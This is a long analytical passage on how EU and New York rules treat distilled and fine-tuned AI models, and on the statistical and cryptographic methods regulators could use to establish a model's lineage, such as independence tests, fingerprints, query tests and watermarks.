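This is still possible even though the annex implies that a teacher and its student can be the same model. They are the same whenever a developer has a model write answers and then trains it further on the best of them. The model's earlier training compute is already in the total, and the annex may mention this case only to stop providers from counting that compute twice.

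S would come under continuous risk assessment and lose the open-source exemptions only if it counted as a stage of P.

If P was on the EU market before August 2025, its developer could instead benefit from arguing that S is a later stage of P, since it could then claim the grace period for a student released in 2026. If S is a new model, the rules have applied to it since its release. A regulator should therefore be wary of a developer that treats S as a new model for systemic risk but as a stage of P for deadlines.

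### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature took a more direct approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the original text of the RAISE Act, defined two kinds of frontier model. Paragraph (a) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Paragraph (b) covered any model that a developer produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to a paragraph (a) model, if the student model's own compute cost was more than $5 million. An earlier print of the bill on the Senate's website had no minimum cost for distilled models, so it would have covered even one that a hobbyist trained for a few hundred dollars.

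The clause would have applied the same rules to a student as to its teacher. Before deploying a student, a large developer had to write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy, keep detailed test records, and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy the student if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a weapon attack that killed or seriously injured 100 people. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

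Whether S was over the $5 million line depends on what the cost includes. Assume that each processor achieves 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed the European Commission gives for Nvidia's H100 chip, and rents for $2 an hour. Then:

- S's own training, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, takes 2.1 million processor-hours and costs about $4.2 million.
- Training and P's writing together, 5 × 10^24 FLOP, take 3.5 million processor-hours and cost about $6.9 million.

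The act defined compute cost as the cost of "the final training run", priced at average published cloud rates in the United States when training began. P generated its text before that run, so on a literal reading S cost $4.2 million and the law did not cover it. A small change in the assumptions, such as a price of $2.40 an hour, would raise the cost of S's training alone to $5 million and reverse the result. The developer made the estimate itself, and the act required only that it be reasonable, so a company with a student model near the threshold had some freedom to choose whether the law applied.

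The amount of computing allowed under a dollar limit also depends on the price of computing. At $2 an hour, $5 million buys 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP on these chips, and at $1 an hour it buys twice as much. The European limit does not depend on price, although the same number of FLOP tends to produce a more capable model as training methods improve.

The definition of distillation also had gaps. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". It therefore excluded training a model the same size as P on P's answers. It may also have excluded using P only to grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning, which is not usually classed as supervised learning. The act did not specify how close the student's capabilities had to be to the teacher's, or on which tasks. If S matched P in chemistry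 but was much worse at programming, its developer could have argued either way.

### Who had to comply

Many students met the definition of a frontier model under the clause, but the duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. At the rates above, training P would have cost about $556 million, so P's developer would have qualified and owed duties for any student above the cost line.

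An outside company would usually not have been covered. If it had collected P's answers and trained a $7 million student on them, the student would have been a frontier model, but the company would have needed about 15 such students before its spending passed $100 million. The clause therefore mainly covered small models from companies that were already making large ones. It was sensible to burden these companies, because they already had testers and safety protocols, but the clause left out the companies most likely to make a capable student with little testing.

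### Students of students

The teacher also had to meet paragraph (a), which S could not do because its training used far less than 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer then trained a smaller student, T, on text generated by S. However much T cost, it was outside the clause unless its developer also trained it on P's answers or used more than 10^26 operations on T itself. A developer could therefore have avoided the law by training an intermediate model between P and the model it wanted to sell.

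Capability may decline with each distillation, but some of it can survive. In the experiments with small summarisation models, students still benefited when their teacher was itself a student of DeepSeek's R1. The legislature could have included students of students by letting any frontier model count as the teacher, including one covered by paragraph (b). Coverage would still have ended eventually, because each student had to be smaller than its teacher, have similar capabilities and cost more than $5 million.

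Distilling in a chain also lowers the compute total in the EU. S is 20 times smaller than P, so generating a trillion tokens with it takes only 10^23 FLOP. T is the same size as S, but its total is 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, against 5 × 10^24 for S. The compute used to generate S's training data with P does not count towards T, because it belongs to the training of T's parent. A developer could therefore use S to rewrite P's best answers and pass on much of P's knowledge with a small fraction of the officially counted compute.

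### Why New York removed it

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the old article and defined a frontier model by compute alone. Cooley notes that the amendments removed the dollar thresholds for models and the clause on distillation, and that most of the changes brought New York into line with California. The purpose was to give companies similar rules in two large states, which does not imply that lawmakers had found distilled models safe.

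Training S took 3 per cent of the compute threshold that either state now sets, or 5 per cent if the compute P used to write S's training data counts. New York's definition counts later modifications only if the developer applies them to "a preceding foundation model". P is not a preceding version of S, and the definition does not mention the production of training data.

The case for the old clause is clearest if P's developer recognises the crossing in month 10, keeps P for its own staff and sells only S. Under the original act, using P in-house generally counted as deploying it, and S would have been a frontier model if it exceeded the cost threshold. The developer would have needed a safety protocol for P and probably for S. Under the amended act, S is not a frontier model and in-house use is not deployment, so the developer owes no public transparency report on either model. Customers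 could buy S without learning that P had crossed a danger threshold.

A developer also doesn't need a test to apply a clause on distillation, because it already knows whether it trained S on P's answers. The original duties applied only to companies that had spent $100 million on frontier models, so the clause could not have covered a university laboratory or a start-up with a single inexpensive student model.

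There are also substantial arguments against it. Students learn mainly what their teachers demonstrate, so descent from P does not prove that S is dangerous. A developer that used P only to write customer-service conversations for S would have faced the same paperwork as one that used P to write explanations of virology. The requirement of "similar or equivalent capabilities" might have exempted the first developer, but only after the testing that a simple rule of descent was supposed to make unnecessary.

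Model-written text is also spreading through the public internet, so a developer that trained a modest model on web pages could be using the output of larger models without choosing to. The European Commission faced the same problem and exempted public synthetic data. New York's definition had no such exemption, and again only the vague capability requirement would have excluded ordinary models.

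On balance, the clause was worth keeping for models that a developer distills from its own model, because the developer knows the original and has already tested it. The clause's worst faults were in the drafting. The legislature could have fixed them by including the cost of generating the training data and naming the subjects in which capabilities had to be similar. The subject may come up again, because from January 2028 the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services must publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the law.

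### Students made without the teacher's permission

A customer who can query P can collect its answers and train a student model on them, even if the terms of service forbid it. P's developer may not notice, or may notice but be unable to prove it. The legal question is whether the rules apply to the customer's student, to collecting the answers, or to neither.

In the EU, a student is classified under the same compute limit whether or not P's developer approved it. A customer that trains S and puts it on the EU market under its own name becomes the provider of S. The customer should include the compute P used to generate S's training tokens in the total, but it does not know how big P is. The European Commission gives a substitute figure to modifiers who don't know the original model's compute, but not to developers of students. If S is trained on one trillion tokens from P, it stays below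 10^25 FLOP unless P has more than 3.5 trillion parameters, so a rough guess of P's size would often be good enough.

The ordinary duty to publish a summary of training data, which also applies to open-source providers, does touch on how the student was made. According to Clifford Chance, the Commission's template for the summary includes a category for synthetic data. A provider that had trained on P's answers would have to disclose this kind of source or publish a misleading summary and risk a fine. However, the duty does not require the provider to test what the student learned.

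The original RAISE Act covered the collection of a teacher model's outputs through its rules on safety incidents. National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that unauthorised use of a frontier model was a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A large developer that discovered someone extracting P's knowledge of pathogens would have had 72 hours to tell the state. Its safety protocol also had to describe tests of whether someone could use the model to create another frontier model in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. These duties fell on the company that owned the teacher, and the company that made the student would have owed duties only if it was itself a large developer.

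The amended act no longer treats unauthorised use as an incident in its own right. Its rule on unauthorised access covers only a model's weights, and a company that trains S on P's answers does not access P's weights. If S later helped someone make a weapon, P's developer might not have to report that either, because the definition of catastrophic risk requires an incident involving a frontier model, and S is not one.

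The EU's rule on serious incidents is a little wider. The AI Office counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's parameters. Breaking into a customer's account to query P might be a cyberattack, while paying for an account and violating the terms of service probably is not, although both could produce the same training data.

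A government could go further and act against extraction itself, for example by penalising companies that evade access restrictions or by helping developers share information about suspicious accounts. Such measures could slow the copying of P and protect its developer's investment, but they would not set any safety requirement for S. If the company that made S had already published its weights, anyone who had downloaded them could keep using S even after the company was penalised.

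Laws against extraction would also fail to cover models distilled with permission. Suppose P's developer licenses P's answers to one customer, and another customer collects the same answers through false accounts. Each customer trains a 50-billion-parameter model on those answers. A law against extraction would apply only to the second customer, although the two models could give a weapon-maker the same help.

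## How lineage can be declared, tested and disputed

A developer knows whether it trained S on its own model's answers, but a regulator who finds S, or the partner's fine-tune F, on sale under another company's name doesn't know where the model came from. The regulator must rely on tests or on what the seller declares about the model's *lineage*, the record or proof of which models it was made from. Tests that compare weights can establish shared ancestry almost beyond doubt, but tests that compare answers are less certain. Proving that a student learned from a particular teacher is hardest, unless the teacher's developer prepared in advance.

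### Records from the developer

A developer can log a model's training data, its training settings and when each checkpoint was saved. These logs are the most direct evidence of lineage, but the developer can edit them and has the most to lose from them.

Cryptographic hashes make such records harder to change later. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. If P's developer had hashed C2 on saving it and sent the string to a regulator, the developer could later prove that a particular file was C2 and had existed on that date, without having handed over the weights. A digital signature on the record lets others check who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. If every developer signed a statement linking each new model's hash to its parent's, a regulator could follow the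 chain from C1 to F.

But a hash identifies only one exact file. F has a different hash from C2, and so does a copy of C2 with one weight changed. A signature proves only who made a claim, so the partner could sign a false statement that it had trained F from scratch. An auditor with the checkpoints, logs and data could repeat part of the recorded training and check whether the weights change as recorded. Repeating 1 per cent of the reinforcement learning between C1 and C2 would take 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $700,000 at the prices used earlier for S.

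Developers can also make honest mistakes in their records. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training. According to its documentation, its developers trained it on a text collection with the duplicates removed, but the test strongly suggested that they had used the version with duplicates.

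### Parent tags on public repositories

For models that anyone can download, the main record of lineage is an optional, unverified tag on Hugging Face, where the uploader can name the model's parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a survey by Horwitz and colleagues that found no documented parent for more than 60 per cent of the site's models, though some of these may have had no parent to declare. Records of training data are also incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 152,246 models, mostly ones with at least one like, and could link only 39,942 of them to a training dataset.

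Uploaders can also describe a model's origins in its model card, the documentation page that accompanies it. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analysed over 800,000 models and found that about 60 per cent had no card or a card with no useful information about earlier models. Many of the remaining cards named the family's root model instead of the immediate parent. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that at most about a fifth of all models had a card that named the actual parent. In a family with several checkpoints, a card that said only "based on P" would not show whether F came from P itself or from C2.

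Documentation gets thinner with each generation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used declared tags to build family trees for 1.86 million Hugging Face models. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. On average, a child's model card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The licence changed in 15 per cent of parent–child pairs, usually to a more permissive one. A developer that releases weights with conditions attached therefore cannot assume that people who download a grandchild will see those conditions. Trees built from tags also omit every descendant whose maker did not declare its origin.

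An AI bill of materials, a list of the components behind a model, does not solve this problem if software fills it in from the same tags. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated its bills this way and left missing fields blank because the gaps were part of what it measured. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) argues that most public models are so poorly documented that researchers will have to work out their lineage from the weights.

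### A test for independent weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal test of whether two models with the same design began from separate random weights. The test relies on the order of hidden units, the small computing elements that number in the thousands in each layer of a language model. This order is arbitrary, because swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. The random starting weights determine the order, and ordinary training preserves it. After fine-tuning, unit 5 therefore still resembles unit 5 of the parent. In two models with separate random starts, the units that most resemble each other are in unrelated positions.

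The test has six steps:

1. State the null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to disprove. Here it is that the two models' weights are independent because they came from separate random starting points.
2. Take a matrix of weights from the same layer of each model, with one row for each hidden unit.
3. Measure the similarity of every row in one matrix to every row in the other, and find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity.
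4. Compare this pairing with the natural order, in which unit 1 pairs with unit 1 and so on, using Spearman's rank correlation: r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between the two units in a pair. If every unit pairs with its counterpart, r is 1. If the pairing is random, r is close to 0.
5. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this orderly if the null hypothesis were true.
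6. Combine the p-values from all L layers by Fisher's method, which compares −2Σ ln p with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

For example, suppose a layer has only five units, and the best pairing matches units 1, 2 and 3 with their counterparts but swaps 4 and 5. Then Σd² is 2 and r is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Of the 120 possible pairings, only the perfect one and the four that swap one pair of neighbours are at least this orderly. The p-value is therefore 5/120, or about 0.04. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a partly orderly pairing is extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

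Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B, 210 pairs in all. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values around or below 10^-308, the smallest the software could represent. When they compared Llama 2 with four separately trained models, the weight-based version of the test gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.60, as expected for unrelated models. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test did not identify them as related.

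One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's original training tokens. That is above the one-third threshold the European Commission uses to decide when a modifier becomes a provider. A modifier can therefore change a model enough to take on a provider's duties while the model's ancestry is still clear from its weights.

The p-value is valid if the first model went through ordinary training, whatever happened to the second. P's developer could therefore rely on a low p-value without trusting the company it accused. But the accused company could avoid detection by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which leaves the model's answers unchanged.

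To counter this, Zhu and colleagues designed a second version of the test. It pairs the hidden units of the two models twice, using a different set of internal signals from the same units each time, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling the units changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't hide the relationship. This version also works on models of different designs. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had probably kept when it cut that model down to make Llama 3.2-3B. It has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but on 141 pairs of unrelated models its results were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be.

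A positive result from either version doesn't show how two models are related. F and P would fail the independence test because both descend from C2, but they would also fail if F had come from P. Distilled students with their own random starting weights count as independent, even if a teacher model generated all their training text.

### Fingerprints and family trees

Other methods summarise a model's weights in a compact fingerprint that a tester can store and compare with many others. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a tool, modelDNA, that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model, whereas a full 7-billion-parameter model is roughly 15 gigabytes. It compares the sample with 37 foundation models using four signals. One is a set of singular values, numbers that describe a weight matrix and do not change when someone reorders or rotates its contents. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 for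 similarity to the original on another signal, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

The tool can also estimate the ingredients of a merge. Because merging roughly averages the parents' weights, a sample of the merged model is close to the same average of the parents' samples:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

Here y is the sample from the merged model, each x is a sample from a parent, and the shares α add up to 1. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the true ones. The method works only if the tester has samples from the right parents.

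Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool on 15 real models and 8 possible parents, which gave 13 true pairs and 107 false ones. It identified all 13 true pairs and made no false matches, but with only 107 false pairs tested, the rate of false matches could still be nearly 3 per cent. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, so they set it to give no verdict in doubtful cases. They do not claim that it can withstand deliberate evasion.

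Some methods compare what happens inside models as they process the same text. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal pattern associated with refusing a request. It matched all 76 modified models to the correct one of six families and found almost no similarity between independently trained models. Such a fingerprint may work less well on a model whose refusals someone has deliberately removed, the kind of fine-tune regulators have most reason to look for. *AttnDiff* (2026) measures how a model's attention, the weight it gives to earlier words, shifts when one word in a prompt changes. Related models shift in similar ways and form clusters.

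To reconstruct a family tree, a tester must know which of two related models came first. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* uses a score, calculated from the weights, that should rise or fall steadily as fine-tuning continues. Only one of the layer types it examined showed an almost steady trend. Weight fingerprints may also be less reliable than their early results suggested. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing fingerprints fail to distinguish models in many lineage cases, and proposes combining several geometric signals.

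### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that the Chinese company Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from its competitor Alibaba. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), measured how widely the weights in the attention matrices were spread in each layer of both models. The two models' layer-by-layer measurements had a correlation of 0.927. Pairs of unrelated models usually had correlations between about 0.3 and 0.7.

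Qwen2.5-14B is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, while Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks for each token. The paper proposed that Huawei had "upcycled" the dense model by using its weights as a starting point. It reported a similar match in the feed-forward layers, which contain the hidden units. Huawei's documentation described training on 13 trillion tokens, but the paper argued that this much further training had not erased the fingerprint.

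Huawei denied the claim. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the online repository holding the analysis was then taken down, and no neutral party could rerun the numbers while the international press covered the dispute. People argued for days about the 0.927 score until someone showed it beside the scores of unrelated pairs of models.

The evidence justified an investigation, but it did not prove descent. A correlation between two curves does not give the probability of a match this close between unrelated models. If both companies had followed similar training recipes, the spread of their models' weights might have risen and fallen at similar depths without any copying. The strength of the evidence depends on how often unrelated models with similar recipes score above 0.9. For the feed-forward layers, the paper illustrated the normal difference between separate models with only one pair, Qwen2.5-14B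 and another Qwen model, and one pair cannot show how rare a close match is.

Stronger evidence may have been available to both sides. Zhu and colleagues had published their test for models of different designs five months earlier, but had not tried it on a dense model converted into a mixture of experts. Huawei could have shown an independent examiner its earliest checkpoints. Their weights would have been close to random if Huawei trained the model from scratch, and more like Qwen's than those of later checkpoints if it started from Qwen.

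Earlier disputes also depended on volunteers. In June 2024, outsiders showed that the developers of Llama3-V had substantially copied another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Bin Adil and Aamir cite both cases as reasons for building their tool. They recommend describing weights as "statistically consistent with derivation from X" and always reporting the scores of unrelated models for comparison.

### Comparing answers

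A regulator often has no weights to compare, because a company can sell access to a model while keeping its files private. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the ability to send prompts. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of control models known to be unrelated. For each prompt, the tester records whether the suspect's next token matches each other model's. A fine-tune's tokens usually match its parent's more often than any control's.

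Suppose a regulator suspects that F came from C2 and sends the same 1,000 prompts to F, C2 and ten controls. F agrees with C2 on 620 prompts and with the closest control on 560. The null hypothesis is that F's true rate of agreement with C2 is no higher than with that control. The pooled rate is 0.59, so the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.59 × 0.41 / 1,000), or about 0.022. The observed difference of 0.06 is 2.7 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.003.

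The regulator must repeat the calculation for the other nine controls and correct for making ten comparisons. The Holm–Bonferroni method does this by setting stricter limits for smaller p-values. With an overall limit of 0.05, the smallest of the ten must be below 0.005, the next below 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The closest control has the largest p-value, 0.003, which is below its limit of 0.05. If F agrees with each of the other controls on fewer than 500 prompts, their p-values are below one in a million and also pass. The regulator would then conclude that F probably came from C2.

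Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on over 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 per cent of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of those that existed. Its accuracy depended heavily on the controls. With only four controls chosen at random, 55 per cent of its reports were correct on one set of models and fewer than 10 per cent on another, which included specialised medical and programming models. Unrelated medical models can give similar answers because they were trained on similar material, so a tester who uses only general-purpose controls may mistake that similarity for descent.

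Similar behaviour is weak evidence of shared lineage if the tester hasn't chosen the controls carefully. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, CodeLlama, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than two independently trained models did.

### How false accusations multiply

The worked example involved one suspect, but a regulator looking for every descendant of C2 might test every model on a public website. Suppose the site has 10,000 unrelated models and 20 descendants of C2, and the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of unrelated models. It would flag about 500 of them. If it found 17 of the 20 descendants, only about 3 per cent of the flagged models would be descended from C2. The probability that an accused company is innocent depends partly on how its model came to the regulator's attention, so it is not the same as the p-value.

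A regulator can limit false accusations by dividing the threshold by the number of models tested. For 10,000 models, 0.05 becomes 0.000005, which keeps the chance of any false accusation to at most 5 per cent. F's p-value of 0.003 is above this threshold. With 3,000 prompts and the same rates of agreement, the p-value would fall to about one in a million, below the threshold.

Using more prompts reduces the role of chance, but it also reveals small real similarities that come from shared training data. Nikolić and colleagues found that the share of correct reports fell as the number of prompts rose. Their benchmarks contained many true descendants (383 of the 531 models in the larger one), so the share of correct reports would probably be much lower on a site where descendants of a particular model are rare. A broad scan is therefore best used to choose models for closer examination.

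### Traces of the order of training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a query test that can produce far smaller p-values, though it needs the parent's training records. Language models retain text from late in training slightly better than text from earlier. If the parent's developer shuffled its data before training, as most do, an unrelated model should predict the later passages no better than the earlier ones. A fine-tune inherits its parent's memory, so it should predict the later passages slightly better.

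The tester measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each passage from the parent's training data, then calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the passages' order in training. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the parent's training run. The correlations are small, between about 0.001 and 0.1 when a model is tested on its own data, but they are clearly detectable over many passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tunes of the open Pythia and OLMo models and obtained p-values of at most 10^-8 in all but six cases. Three of the fine-tunes that were hardest to detect had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a developer who hid a model's lineage this way would also have made the model worse.

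A p-value of 10^-8 would remain significant even after a search of a million models. The method still works, with little extra effort, if the suspect returns only text and not probabilities. But running it requires P's training data in order, which developers keep secret for commercial and copyright reasons. The researchers suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs only the parent's next-token probabilities and the suspect's text answers. Like Nikolić and colleagues, it assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to evade the test.

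In principle, training order could also show which checkpoint a fine-tune came from. F should show traces of C2's training data but not of any data used to train P after the developer saved C2. That later training was reinforcement learning, however, and the published experiments concern the order of pre-training data.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from text alone, such as posts on a social media account. In one method, the developer repeats the last part of the model's training several times on reshuffled data, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than it fits these copies. This worked on a few hundred tokens, but mostly with very small models. For P, repeating the last 1 per cent of pre-training would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP per copy, as much as all of S's training.

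### Tests for distilled students

If a distilled student starts from random weights, it shares no weights with its teacher that could be compared. If it starts from another company's open model, as DeepSeek's students did, a weight test would show a link to that company's model, not to the teacher. Evidence that a student learned from a particular teacher has to come from the student's behaviour or from records.

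The best-developed approach is a watermark. When P writes text, its software slightly favours certain tokens according to a secret rule that depends on the preceding tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can detect that the favoured tokens appear more often than expected. A student trained on enough of this text learns some of the same preferences. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing methods for detecting distillation often require the developer to have added a watermark in advance. If P's developer started watermarking in month 10, it could not use the watermark to detect students trained on answers that P wrote earlier.

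*Watermark Basins* (2026) tested this approach on 1,200 students of one 14-billion-parameter teacher, using worked solutions to mathematics problems. With the test set to wrongly flag one unrelated model in 1,000, it detected 79 per cent of the students under one watermark setting and 45 per cent under another, so a negative result doesn't rule out distillation. The best earlier method that relied only on a suspect's text detected 29 and 1.3 per cent respectively. Further training on clean data makes the trace harder to detect from the student's text, but someone with the student's weights can still identify it easily.

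*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark built into the teacher model's weights, so it survives if someone steals them. The researchers had the teacher continue 40,000 passages and trained a Llama model on the results, and the watermark transferred. But models trained on an unmarked teacher's output triggered false alarms slightly more often than the 1 per cent target, so the researchers recommend including such models as controls when setting the detection threshold.

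Researchers have also begun to test for distillation without a watermark. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained two groups of comparison models, one on the teacher's written reasoning and the other only on the correct answers. They measured how well a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning and used the comparison models to convert its score into a p-value. With a cutoff of 0.02, the test detected every distilled suspect. The study had only one teacher and one type of suspect. A 2 per cent false alarm rate would also mean 200 wrong accusations among 10,000 models that were not distilled from the teacher.

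A model sometimes identifies itself as another company's model, but this is weak evidence of distillation. The public internet contains many conversations with well-known chatbots, and a model trained on web pages can pick up their names. A developer can also change the name a model gives with a system prompt or a little fine-tuning, so a student that gives its own name may still have been distilled from P.

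Public text weakens the other tests too. If users have posted P's answers online, a model trained on web pages may acquire traces of P's watermark even if its developer never used P. A positive result shows at most that P's text was in the training data, not how it got there. How it got there matters legally because the European Commission leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data when it counts a student's training compute. To show that a company collected the answers itself, a regulator would need records such as P's query logs, the company's payments or its data-collection code. Proving unauthorised distillation takes the same kind of evidence.

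### How much a regulator could prove

A regulator needs less proof to open an inquiry than to impose a fine. The table shows the strongest evidence it could reasonably expect for each kind of relative, assuming P's developer cooperates and nobody has tried to hide the relationship.

| Relative | With the suspect's weights | With queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of C2 or P | Certain, from a matching hash | Strong, from matching answers to many prompts |
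| Quantised copy | Near certain, from weight comparison | Strong, from close agreement |
| Fine-tune such as F | Near certain that it shares ancestry with P; dated records needed to show which checkpoint it came from | Strong with ordered training data; otherwise enough to justify an inquiry |
| Merge | Strong, with estimated shares, if the parents are known | Usually enough only for an inquiry |
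| Student such as S, teacher watermarked | Strong that it trained on P's text | Moderate to strong if positive; little value if negative |
| Student such as S, no watermark | Weak without training records | Weak |

Shared ancestry is rarely in dispute for checkpoints the developer still holds, such as C1. A regulator is more likely to need proof of when the developer saved each one, which only dated logs or hashes can provide.

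Weight tests require the weights of both the reference model and the suspect model. P's developer may not want to give its weights to a regulator, and if it runs the test itself, it has a commercial interest in the result. An independent laboratory could hold both sets of weights in confidence. The laboratory would also have to check that the accused company had submitted the model it sells. It could send the same prompts to the company's service and to the submitted model and compare the outputs, though small differences in software might prevent an exact match.

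In the EU, the AI Office could use a query test to decide which companies to ask for weights or training logs. If a company refused, a rule could presume that its model was a descendant until the company showed otherwise. This presumption would be reasonable for a suspected fine-tune with a p-value of 10^-8 against C2, because the company could disprove the claim by submitting its weights to an independence test. It would be much less fair for a suspected student, because a developer cannot easily prove that none of its trillions of training tokens came from P.

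## Copies made before anyone knew the threshold was crossed

A lineage test can show that F descends from C2, but not who must act on that or from what date. When P's developer recognised in month 10 that P had crossed a capability threshold, the partner had held C2 for two months and had already made F from it. Until then, neither company had known of any danger.

### Three dates

The legal position of each copy depends on when it was made, when the model crossed the threshold and when someone recognised the crossing. Suppose that P's developer spent five months on pre-training, saved C2 in month 7, delivered it in month 8 and finished P in month 9, the same month the partner finished F. The compute crossing is easy to date. P passed the EU limit of 10^25 FLOP a thirtieth of the way through pre-training, on about the fifth day. Every copy in the family except the very early C0 was made after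 that.

The capability crossing is much harder to date. In month 10 the developer knows only that the finished P can do something dangerous, and P may have gained the ability at almost any point in training. The developer can narrow the range by testing old checkpoints. If it had saved 31 before P, it could find the earliest dangerous checkpoint in five tests by testing the middle one, discarding the half that can't contain the crossing, and repeating. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, so five in a row would take 20 weeks or more. Testing several checkpoints at once would be faster but would need more staff.

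This search works only if the ability never declines during training, but DeepSeek's R1 family didn't improve on every test from one stage to the next. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. C2 might fall short of the threshold as it stands but cross it after a few weeks of specialised training. In practice a developer can offer only a range of dates, so a rule that depends on the exact day the model crossed the threshold will invite disputes.

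If the model crossed the threshold after month 7, C2 never had the ability, though it may be a good starting point for someone who wants to recreate it. If the model crossed earlier, the developer sent out a dangerous model without knowing. The developer knew what it was handing over only when it sent copies after month 10.

### When duties begin in the EU

In most cases, the European Commission treats a provider's duties as starting when its model crosses the threshold, even if no one has recognized the crossing yet. A provider that disagrees can send arguments with its notification, but the duties apply until the day the Commission tells the provider it has accepted those arguments.

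If the provider's information turns out to have been substantially incomplete or misleading, the Commission can reverse its decision, and the model "becomes" a systemic-risk model. The guidelines do not specify whether the duties apply from the reversal or from when the model first crossed the threshold. Dating them from the reversal would reward a provider that had left out its worst test results.

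The Commission can also designate a model itself, and the starting date then depends on its reason.

| How the model enters the class | When the provider's duties begin |
|---|---|
| Its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP | When it passes the limit |
| The provider contests this and loses | When it passed the limit, with no pause for the dispute |
| The provider contests this and wins | When it passed the limit, ending when the Commission informs the provider |
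| The Commission designates it because the provider failed to notify | When it met the condition |
| The Commission designates it for equivalent capabilities or impact | When the Commission informs the provider |

Only the last route depends on recognition. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and delivers it to a customer in month 8, and the Commission designates it in month 10. The delivery breached no systemic-risk duties because the developer had none in month 8. From month 10, the developer must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its lifecycle. The Commission understands the lifecycle to include the model's use, so the assessment must cover the customer's copy from then on. This is fair to a developer that could not have predicted the designation, but the customer had the model for two months before anyone had to test it for systemic risks.

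C2 gets no such allowance, because it was already far over the limit when the partner received it. The Commission regards copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as placing it on the market. If the partner is in the EU, the deal was commercial, and the grace period for older models did not apply, the developer should have notified the Commission long before, and a signatory of the Code should have completed a full risk assessment before the delivery. These duties began before the discovery in month 10, which requires the developer to revise its assessment and will lead the AI Office to ask why the month 8 assessment missed the danger.

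The partner's fine-tuning fell below the one-third mark, so the partner is normally not F's provider and no provider duties start for it, even after the discovery in month 10. If the Commission decided that the partner was the provider of a systemic-risk model, its duties would, under the general rule, run from the day it finished F in month 9, before anybody had warned it. A sensible regulator would be unlikely to fine the partner for that month, but the guidelines contain no explicit protection for a modifier who didn't know of the danger.

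### When a safe reference model loses its status

The Code has one explicit rule about what happens to other models when a model proves riskier than its developer thought. The rule covers safe reference models, which are accepted models that a developer can compare a related model to in order to clear it with less testing.

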